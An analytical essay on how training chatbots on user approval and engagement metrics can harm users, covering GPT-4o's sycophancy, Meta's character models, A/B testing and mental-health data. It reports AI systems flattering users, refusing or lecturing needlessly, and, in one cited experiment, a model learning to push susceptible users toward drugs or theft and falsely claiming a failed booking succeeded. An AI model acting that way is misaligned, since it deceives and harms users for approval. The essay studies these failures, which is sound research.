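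In December, after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on LM Arena, Altman declared a "code red". In his memo, as Schechner and colleagues report it, he asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said the company should, for example, be at the top of LM Arena. Similar data had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that it had changed its training to keep feedback from having too much influence. The memo shows that a competitor's success renewed the demand for users' approval only seven months after the rollback, though given OpenAI's reply, it doesn't show that the company was repeating its mistake.

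### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, although some business and education customers kept it in custom chatbots until April. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates this at about 100,000 people.

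The percentage probably understates demand because it counts free users, who couldn't select GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could have chosen it. Even so, the great majority of paying users had switched to other models, which suggests that most people didn't need such an agreeable model to keep using ChatGPT.

Some who stayed were deeply attached and protested again, and a few used OpenAI's API to build replacements. They complained that GPT-5.2, the latest model, was cold, partly because of safeguards against unhealthy attachment. OpenAI had already used feedback from GPT-4o's admirers to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it promised in the retirement notice to address "overly cautious or preachy responses". Some of those responses were surely false refusals and needless lectures, but someone the model had discouraged from relying on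 it would probably call that preachy too.

The company may have to disclose more about these decisions. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded its records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states filed lawsuits in October, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares them to earlier claims against Meta over social media.

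### How Meta trained its characters to be engaging

Meta has published far more figures than OpenAI. Its researchers, Nie and colleagues, openly write that they aimed to improve the breadth and depth of engagement with AI characters, many of which users create themselves. Between March 2024 and March 2025 they built 15 versions of their model, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. They started from Llama 3.1, Meta's general-purpose language model.

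A company can count return visits, but it can't calculate how many more visits a particular sentence will cause. Meta therefore needed a stand-in that could score individual replies. Each version went through roughly the same cycle:

1. The team collected recent conversations with the current model, filtered them for privacy and safety, and selected a varied sample.
2. Trained annotators read pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one. The team used these choices to train a preference model.
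3. Language models wrote several replies to each sampled message. If the highest-scoring reply passed a threshold, it went into the training set for the next version.
4. After training on those examples, the new version went through reinforcement learning, with the preference model supplying the scores.
5. The team tested the result offline and then in its usual one-week A/B test.

The preference model gives each reply a score r and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

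P(annotators prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If reply A scores one point higher than reply B, the predicted chance that annotators prefer A is 73%, rising to 88% for a two-point lead. The scores were only moderately accurate. The last preference model with results in the paper picked the reply annotators preferred 75% of the time in recorded conversations and 65% in live ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

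Meta also had models that predicted whether users would continue a chat or give a thumbs up, but it decided against using them directly in reinforcement learning. Its reasons help explain what went wrong with HH. Users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the character was thanking them or wishing them good night. A model that predicted thumbs up would therefore reward flattery, which Nie and colleagues compare to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Users also tended to rate the final answer rather than a clarifying question, so the same model would favour a long answer over asking what the person meant.

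Meta instead relied mainly on annotators. They are probably harder to flatter than users, because the conversations aren't their own and they have no habit of using the chatbot. But Meta asked them which reply was more engaging, and a more engaging reply isn't necessarily better for the user.

### Seven of eight releases with a positive lift

The table gives results for the eight versions after launch. The win rate is how often the preference model scored the new version's reply above the previous version's. "Users" means messages from the public, and "internal" means conversations with staff and contractors. A dagger marks a lift whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

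| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, users | Win rate, internal | False refusals, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38%† | +3.52%† | 52.2% | 49.7% | – |
| 9 | +1.73% | +1.38%† | 53.6% | 59.4% | 48.8% |
| 10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% | 30.7% |
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% | 28.5% |
| 12 | +0.05%† | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% | 26.5% |
| 13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% | 19.3% |
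| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% | 14.9% |
| 15 | +0.41%† | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% | 20.4% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions had a positive lift, up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. That count is correct for each metric separately, but only six versions improved on both, and four of those had statistically significant gains on both.

If each gain had lasted and built on the one before, the eight releases would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. The real effect could have been smaller, because each test ran for only a week and some of the interest in a new version may have worn off. Nie and colleagues say that model updates don't account for all of the growth they observed.

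Changes other than better conversation also contributed. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, which alone raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as the whole release did. In version 10 the characters began sending pictures without being asked. Meta also used A/B tests to choose between reinforcement learning methods, and switched to one that raised breadth by 1.52%.

### Version 12

In 70.7% of comparisons, the preference model scored version 12's reply to a message from the public above version 11's. This was the highest rate for any version, but in the live experiment breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

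Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A preference model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and its scores are reliable only for similar replies. As reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot towards higher scores, the chatbot eventually produces replies unlike those the annotators judged, and some of these score highly by mistake. Further training then reinforces those replies. The preference model had rated version 12 worse than its predecessor on internal conversations, where the win rate had fallen to 43.7%. This was a sign that the improvement was specific to one kind of data.

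Meta responded with a rule that win rates should stay below 65% and ideally near 60%. Nie and colleagues write that later versions stayed within it, but version 14's rate was 68.1%, and that version had the largest gain in breadth of any release. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done very well. Version 12 differed from both in having a gap of 27 percentage points between its two win rates, compared with about 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. A large gap may be a better warning sign than a win rate above 65%, though one failure is too little evidence to be sure.

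Live testing succeeded here. Offline scores had climbed while the product got worse at what Meta wanted from it, and an A/B test revealed this within a week. But the preference model is a proxy for engagement, which is itself a proxy for what is good for users. Because the experiment measured engagement directly, it could show that the preference model had stopped tracking engagement, but it would not have shown if engagement had also stopped tracking what was good for users.

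### Fewer refusals, less preaching and no measure of wellbeing

Meta's characters also became less cautious in ways that were probably mostly good. Nie and colleagues write that false refusals of users' messages fell from over 20% to under 5%, but this doesn't match their version-by-version figures, shown above. In those, the rate fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 14.9% in version 14, then rose to 20.4% in version 15, and was never below 5%. Both sets of figures show a substantial fall, which users had good reason to welcome.

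The share of replies with a preachy tone fell from 26.9% in version 3 to 18.6% in version 6, the last for which the paper gives a figure. A related measure, the share of replies judged not preachy, rose from 76.3% in version 4 to 94.9% in version 11, so the trend seems to have continued after launch.

An AI judge made these classifications, and it looked only for too much caution. The paper has no matching figures for replies the character should have refused to give or for warnings a user needed and didn't get. The preachiness score would improve if a character stopped lecturing people about harmless jokes, but it could also improve if the character stopped questioning a user's plan to quit their medication.

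The paper treats safety mainly as a requirement for launch. The safety standards came from Llama 3.1, and filters also blocked prompts and replies classed as unsafe during chats. These are real protections, but meeting a launch requirement doesn't show whether version 14, which had an 8.8% gain in breadth, produced more or fewer harmful replies than version 13. Meta could presumably have worked this out, since its filters were already classifying replies in production.

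The paper also has no measure of wellbeing for any version, although it describes the product as a place for "entertainment, social connections and well-being". It reports nothing on loneliness, dependence or time with other people, and no score for sycophancy. The closest measure is the share of replies with positive sentiment, which rose from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8, and which Nie and colleagues present as an improvement. Cheerful replies needn't be sycophantic, but a character that had learned to agree with everything would probably also raise that share.

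None of this shows that Meta's characters harmed anyone. People often talk to a character for fun, and those who enjoy it and come back have largely got what they wanted. Engagement is a more natural goal for such a product than for an assistant that people ask about their health or business plans. But romantic role-play was one of the uses Meta tracked, and for someone who depends on a character, returning more often could mean either comfort or a worsening habit.

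### Why OpenAI called its result a failure and Meta called its results a success

People liked HH and came back more often, which is roughly what Meta wanted from its characters. If OpenAI had judged HH only by those measures, as Meta judged its releases once they had passed the safety gate, it would have had no reason to withdraw it. OpenAI could call HH a mistake because its Model Spec had a rule against flattery, a standard that didn't depend on the experiment. Its failure was having no test for that rule, so it didn't detect the problem in the live experiment and then gave the results more weight than the concerns of people who had noticed something wrong.

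Meta measured its declared goal, engagement, reported the results with confidence intervals, and identified the one release that fell clearly short. It was also more careful than OpenAI about training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But its method can't show whether engagement was a good goal, and measuring engagement better would not change that. Version 12 counts as the failure because people used it slightly less. The paper doesn't show whether it was worse for them than the versions that succeeded.

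## What approval and return visits reward in a chatbot

Neither OpenAI's account of HH nor Meta's paper shows whether people were worse off with the versions they preferred. Other researchers have tested this more directly. They varied a trait of the chatbot, such as how readily it agreed with the user, and measured both how much users liked it and how users' judgment, attachment or mood changed. Some of what users reward seems to be bad for them, but a more engaging chatbot isn't always worse for them.

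### Agreement about personal conflicts

The best evidence of harm concerns sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined they had written a post on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Reddit users had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either sided with the poster or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third experiment, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot.

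Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was with the sycophantic version.

| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
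| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Yet people in the live chat rated the sycophantic version's answers 0.46 points higher, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to use it again for similar questions (by 0.61 points, or 13%).

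A friendly tone didn't significantly change how strongly people felt they were in the right, so making a model less gushing won't solve the problem if it still takes the user's side. People trusted a reply less when it was labeled as written by an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

However, the live experiment compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, not with an honest one. According to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, such as leaving someone out or getting involved in somebody else's business, and no outsider judged who was at fault. Some people who talked to the critical chatbot may therefore have become willing to apologise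 when they had done nothing wrong. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because they came with an outside verdict, but the participants had no real relationship to lose.

The experiments also lacked a neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Participants may have preferred the sycophantic chatbot partly because they disliked being told off. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since just over half of the participants still chose the flattering chatbot in the experiment mentioned earlier that included a neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured only whether people intended to return, but OpenAI employees said that HH's users did come back more often.

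At the time, commercial models behaved much like the sycophantic version. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models released in 2025 or earlier on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

### Thumbs ratings in ordinary use

Experiments like these can't show how often such conversations happen or how people rate them when nobody is studying them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined both questions using conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

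- Claude might distort what the user believes about reality, for example by confirming that government agencies are stalking them.
- The user might hand over a moral judgment, such as whether their partner is a bad person.
- The user might hand over actions that express their values, for instance by having Claude write every message they send to someone they are dating.

Another Claude model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe". On a sample that people had also rated, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of theirs.

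Only 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. Anthropic reports that the users involved were mostly people who repeatedly asked Claude for guidance on personal, emotionally charged decisions.

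Sharma and colleagues also analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The pattern was consistent across topics, so generous ratings of conversations about relationships can't be the only explanation.

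Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgment against their own values. This is partly a result of the method, because the classifier counted regret as one of those signs, such as a user writing "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. But when there were signs that users had come to believe something false, approval was still above average. Someone who has become convinced of a conspiracy has no reason to tap thumbs down, and most of these users never expressed regret. A company could collect many more ratings without discovering this kind of harm.

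These are correlations, and "potential" covers many conversations that did no damage. A person who asks for the exact words to end a relationship may benefit from getting them. The same users might have rated a franker reply even higher, but nobody showed them one. Still, the ratings show that a company can't rely on users' approval to detect these conversations.

### Liking a warm chatbot and wanting more of it

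Besides flattering users, a chatbot can appeal to them by acting like a friend. It can joke, claim to have feelings, talk about itself and show interest in the user. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the effects of this "relationship-seeking" behaviour. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that made the model more friend-like when added and more distant when subtracted. They varied the pattern's strength to produce five versions of the model, from −1 (very distant) to +1 (very friend-like).

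The study randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version of the chatbot, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional topics and half debated government policy. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

Addiction researchers distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, because people sometimes keep wanting things they no longer much enjoy. The trial showed signs of this. In the first session, people rated the friend-like versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the friend-like versions and warmed to the distant ones. Meanwhile, sadness at finishing the week's conversations rose in every group, and rose faster with the friend-like versions. At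 the end, people who had used those versions were also 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. They didn't find the friend-like versions more helpful, either at the start or later.

A one-week launch test would therefore compare the versions when the friend-like ones were near their most appealing. If the company collected ratings for a month, most of the initial advantage would disappear. An advantage in return visits might not fade in the same way, since these depend on how much people want to use the chatbot as well as how much they like it. Kirk and colleagues couldn't check this because they paid participants to attend, so nobody knows how much the extra attachment would have changed voluntary use.

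The researchers also sorted participants into four groups according to whether each person's liking and wanting of the AI rose or fell. About 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. Some of these people would have ended up in this group by chance, because ratings fluctuate and everyone had to fall into one of the four. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a friend-like version instead of a distant one, about one more person showed the pattern. When Kirk and colleagues compared people who discussed emotional topics with a friend-like version with those who debated policy with a distant one, they found one more for every 11 people. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

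None of this had a measurable effect on health. Friend-like versions changed an index of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and an index of loneliness and social connection by 0.04, also indistinguishable from zero. That rules out all but a very small average effect, good or bad, over a month. Sharma and colleagues cite another randomised trial, by Luettgau and colleagues, that also found no lasting benefit to wellbeing.

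The topic mattered slightly more than the chatbot's personality. People who discussed their emotions for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (by 0.06 standard deviations). Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group was better off and the emotional group was no worse off. People weren't randomly assigned to one session or a month, but the result suggests that emotional conversations failed to provide a benefit rather than directly causing harm.

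Users' preferences also limit how friendly live tests are likely to make a chatbot. People liked the moderately friend-like version (+0.5) best and became most attached to it, while the most extreme version put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 commercial models on the same scale, and the median model from 2025 scored about +0.28. Live tests would probably have made that model friendlier.

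### A more engaging voice and heavy use

The month-long trial of 981 ChatGPT users that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab showed people becoming more willing to confide in an AI. It also produced the most favourable result for an engaging design. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial's effects on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use. The researchers randomly assigned each person a type of topic and either text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice.

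People who used ChatGPT with the engaging voice spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day on it, 42% longer than the 4.4 minutes for people who used text. A company judging by time spent would have chosen the engaging voice, and that might have been the right choice. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people with the engaging voice were slightly less lonely than those with text (0.03 points on a four-point scale) and less dependent on the chatbot (0.11 points on a five-point scale).

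Adjusting for time makes this result harder to interpret, because the voice was one reason people talked for longer. If longer use does harm, the adjustment hides part of the voice's effect. The benefits also shrank among heavier users. But making a chatbot more reserved doesn't automatically make it safer, since the neutral voice did worse than the engaging one among these users. For them, the neutral voice was associated with less time spent with other people and more problematic use than text was. It also failed to offer support in 12.6% of its messages, compared with 8.3% for the engaging voice.

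The trial is better known for another finding, that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is a correlation, because people chose how far to exceed the daily minimum. Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' initial loneliness, but someone whose month went badly may have talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all made people lonelier. Average loneliness fell slightly, possibly because of the season. A company can reasonably treat heavy use as a sign that someone may need help, but it doesn't show that the chatbot caused their problems.

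### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed early on how badly training on users' approval can go. The researchers had Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained it to write more replies like those that got a thumbs up and fewer like those that got a thumbs down.

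Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging simulated users to take drugs or steal if they had said they wanted to. In another test, it had to book travel with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

In those runs, all the users rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy conversations with mostly sensible users and as few as 2% who were susceptible to harmful encouragement. The model learned to give most users sound advice and the susceptible ones harmful encouragement.

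A made-up example shows why training would produce this result. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of sound advice about drinking and 20% approve of encouragement to keep drinking. Among susceptible users, 40% approve of the advice and 95% approve of the encouragement. If 2% of users are susceptible, giving everyone advice gets 79.2% approval and giving everyone encouragement gets 21.5%. Giving ordinary users advice and susceptible users encouragement gets 80.3%. The gain over giving everyone advice is only about one percentage point, but training can still produce this behavior if the model can tell the groups apart.

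Susceptible users were fairly easy to identify in the experiment because their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users may give fewer clues, although a long conversation, or memory of earlier ones, could reveal a lot.

The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no problem.

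Evidence from commercial systems since then has been less extreme. OpenAI's use of thumbs ratings in April 2025 contributed to a model that flattered people in general, with no sign that it had learned to single out susceptible users. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, a broader standard than whether the user was pleased. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best answer from samples of increasing size. Picking from more answers did not much change how often the chosen answer was disempowering.

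Raw thumbs ratings would probably have pushed the model toward disempowering answers, so the broader standard seems to have helped. But the preference model still often picked one when a better answer was available. The prompts were artificial and the automatic grader was inconsistent, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Launch tests as an optimiser

Most updates to a model change more than their developers intended. Even a line added to the system prompt for a rare situation can affect how the model handles every other message. If the company releases only updates that bring people back more often, it keeps whatever side effects helped to bring them back, even if it never trains the model on user data. The gradual drift towards fewer warnings over dozens of launch tests is one example of this effect.

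Evolution works in much the same way, keeping some random changes and discarding others. The process also resembles a basic form of reinforcement learning in which each attempt scores 1 or 0 and only those that score 1 change the model.

Many of the updates that survive testing will make the model more useful, since people also return to products that help them. Others might make it less willing to say "I don't know", because a user who hears that may try a competitor. The model might add a follow-up question to an answer that was already complete, or recommend a paid upgrade when a rival offers the same feature free.

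A launch test that ends in a yes-or-no decision provides at most one bit of information, so 50 tests provide at most 50 bits, while a training run can use millions of ratings. Launch tests probably did little to shape models' behaviour up to 2025 compared with training. They could matter more as companies run more of them, especially if each test compares several candidates, since picking the best of eight versions provides up to three bits.

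### When selection helps users and when it harms them

Whether this kind of selection is good for users depends on what varies between the versions. The following illustration uses invented figures. Let V be the change in a chatbot's real value to its users, and let D be the change in its pull, meaning anything that brings people back without benefiting them. The company's metric records the sum of the two, and each unit of pull costs the user c:

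M = V + D

welfare = V − cD

Assume that V and D vary independently from one update to the next, following normal distributions centred on zero. V has a variance of 1 and D has a variance of s, so a large s means that updates differ more in pull than in value. If an update raises the metric by m, the best guess is that value and pull contributed in proportion to their variances:

expected V = m / (1 + s)

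expected D = sm / (1 + s)

expected welfare = m(1 − cs) / (1 + s)

The table shows the results when each unit of pull costs the user half a unit of welfare (c = 0.5).

| Variance of pull (s) | Share of the metric's gain that is real value | Welfare per unit gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | +0.70 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.25 |
| 2 | 33% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | −0.20 |
| 9 | 10% | −0.35 |

Selection helps users when s is below 1/c, which is 2 here, and harms them when it is above.

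The effect accumulates over repeated tests. If a company tests 20 updates and releases every one that raises the metric, each test adds about 0.4 standard deviations of M on average. If s is 1, the 20 tests raise the metric by 11.3 and user welfare by 2.8. If s is 4, they raise the metric even more, by 17.8, but lower user welfare by 3.6.

Testing on more people wouldn't help, because it would reduce the random error in measuring M. That error adds to the denominator of the welfare formula, so it weakens selection for the wrong thing without changing its direction. With s at 4, an error variance of 5 would reduce the expected harm from 0.2 to 0.1 per unit gained, and a larger experiment would move the harm back toward 0.2.

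The value of c depends on the kind of pull. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a friendlier manner did no measurable harm to people's health, though it may have taken up their time. If c is zero, selection always helps users, even if much of the metric's gain is worth nothing to them. Taking a user's side in a quarrel probably has a much higher c, since it can make the user less willing to repair a relationship they care about.

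When real improvements are hard to find, a model's appeal is easier to change than its usefulness. Making a model more accurate about medicines may take better data and a new training run, while a sentence in the system prompt can make it friendlier. Kirk and colleagues changed how much people liked a model with one adjustment that had no detectable effect on how helpful they found it. Users also notice a warm tone at once but may never learn that an answer was wrong, so some real improvements barely affect approval or return visits.

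Careful screening before the live test can make this worse. If a company keeps only the candidates that score best on intelligence and safety, as OpenAI did before it chose HH, the finalists will be about equally capable and differ mainly in personality. User metrics are more trustworthy when a company compares a much more capable model with its predecessor, because then V varies a lot.

Value and pull can also be correlated. Clear explanations, for example, can make a chatbot both more useful and more pleasant. If V and D have a correlation of 0.5 and s is 4, the expected loss per unit gained falls from 0.2 to about 0.07. If the correlation is −0.5, so that more valuable updates tend to have less pull, the loss rises to 0.5. Value and pull are probably negatively correlated for some caution settings, because a warning that a user needs makes the chatbot more valuable but less appealing.

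## Harms that an average over test users does not show

The model of value and pull gives every user the same cost, c, for each unit of pull, but the actual harm varies enormously between users. A flattering reply about a business idea may do nothing to most people but lead someone in a manic episode to lose their savings. A relative who has never used a chatbot may also lose money they lent to that person. An average over test users hides the user's loss, and it leaves out the relative's because the relative is not a test user. Premise 3, that the effects on test users during the experiment stand for all the effects that matter, can therefore be false even when a company measures exactly what it set out to measure.

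### Statistical power and rare harm

Companies commonly aim for 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. They usually combine this with a 5% significance threshold, at which two identical versions would appear to differ in 5% of tests. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a user returns the next day, each arm needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

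people, where p₁ is the rate in the control arm and p₂ the rate in the test arm. The 7.85 follows from the chosen power and threshold.

Suppose a new model raises daily return from 50% to 50.5%. The formula gives about 157,000 people per arm to detect this. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the new model also raised that share by 10% in relative terms, to 0.077%, detecting the rise would take about 2.35 million people per arm, 15 times as many, even if the company recognised every case.

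With only 157,000 people per arm, the company would expect 110 cases in the control arm and 121 in the test arm. The difference between two arms of that size varies by about 15 cases by chance, so the test would have roughly an 11% chance of detecting this 10% rise. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the condition became about 42% more common. Among the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, a 10% rise would mean 56,000 more people a week, and a 42% rise about 235,000.

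A company as large as OpenAI can run the bigger experiment, since two arms of 2.35 million people are less than 1% of ChatGPT's users. The problem is therefore choosing a safety test's size based on what is needed to measure return visits. But no company recognises every case. Suppose an automatic detector finds 70% of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. More than half of its flags are false, and each arm needs about 7.9 million people. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

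For even rarer harms, a test will most likely have no cases. If none of n people suffers a harm, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 157,000 people and no cases, the rate could be as high as about 1.9 in 100,000, or up to 19,000 people among a billion users.

Testing the model's replies in conversations chosen to be difficult takes far fewer people than a live experiment. OpenAI scores new models on more than 1,000 challenging conversations about mental health, and its October 2025 update raised the share of satisfactory replies from 27% to 92%. The company estimates that 0.01% of real messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so finding 1,000 of them by random sampling would take about ten million messages. But these offline tests measure only the model's replies, not what happens to users afterwards. Clinicians who rated replies like these agreed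 only 71–77% of the time.

Ordinary users may not notice even a large change in how a model handles rare cases. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In simulated high-risk cases spanning several conversations, the company's updates improved safe responses by 52% where the user might harm others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. In everyday chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. The safeguard therefore made everyday chats little or no worse for users, but if a later update broke it, a test of user preferences would probably not reveal the loss.

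### OpenAI's estimates of distress among its users

To produce its figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to identifying conversations that involve psychosis, suicide or emotional reliance, and outside clinicians reviewed its definitions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's safety team then analysed a statistical sample of conversations that took place after GPT-5's release in August 2025. OpenAI did not publish the sample size or its detection error rates.

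| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per 800 million users | People per billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs, while the one for messages includes implicit ones. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up.

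The last column applies the 2025 rates to the current audience. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* has since put the number above a billion. Neither the February update nor the one in May that introduced safety summaries included new rates. The true rates may have changed, because the models and the users have. OpenAI also warned in 2025 that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

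Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5–15% of the population, would be especially susceptible to constant validation. That estimate doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure, which counts people who already showed signs rather than everyone at risk.

These figures count signs of distress but don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. Among a billion people, many would have had a psychotic episode or thought about suicide even without chatbots. A live experiment has an advantage over a survey of conversations here, because randomly assigning users to models can show whether one model produces more of these signs than another.

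More signs of distress in a model's conversations needn't mean that its users are more distressed. People may confide suicidal thoughts to a model they find sympathetic and hide them from one that answers with a standard list of phone numbers. The sympathetic model would look worse because its users were more open. A company would have to read the conversations, or ask people later how they were, to find out whether users were more distressed or just more open.

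Detection in live use can also fail in the cases that matter most. For Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's account. No alerts reached the parents. OpenAI answered that alerts can take hours to start working after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests had probably ended by then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Reuters story. The testers replied that they had linked some of the accounts for long enough. The failures make it implausible that OpenAI recognizes every such conversation. They don't show that its estimates miss the same conversations, because an alert to a parent needs more certainty than a statistical count does.

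### Dependence, lost skills and other slow effects

A one-week test, such as those Meta runs on its characters, can't show an effect that takes months to appear. A student who gets full solutions every night may hand in excellent homework all term, then find in the final exam that they can't solve a problem alone. Someone who ends a friendship after a chatbot takes their side may regret it a year later. Shi and colleagues ran their month-long study partly because the preference for AI that people stated right after a conversation might have faded soon afterwards.

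The classic measurement of a slow effect comes from Google's search ads. Showing more ads brings in more clicks at first, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. Running an A/B test for longer didn't measure this learning well. As Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, the immediate effect of showing more ads was much larger than the learning effect, and it changed with the seasons and with other changes to the system. Those fluctuations could hide the learning effect.

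They solved the problem with two changes to the experiment:

1. After several months in which the arms saw different ads, Google showed both arms the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned earlier. The researchers call this stage a post-period.
2. To see the learning while it happened, they ran a second group that saw the new ads too, but picked new members for it every day. Comparing the long-exposed users with these newcomers on the same day removed the immediate effect, because both groups were seeing the same thing.

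The curves that resulted rose or fell quickly at first and then levelled off. The following invented example has the same shape. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 6% at once, but people gradually become 10% less likely to click:

revenue relative to control after t days = 1.06 × [1 − 0.10 × (1 − e^(−t/45))]

With the extra ads, revenue is 4.5% higher than in the control arm after a week, equal to it after about 38 days, 3.2% lower after 90 days and eventually 4.6% lower. A team that relied on a one-week test would launch the ads.

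Google's studies typically exposed people to a change in ads for about three months. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked changed how willing they were to click on ads. Good ads made them more willing, and bad ads made them less willing. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues say this helped both users and the business.

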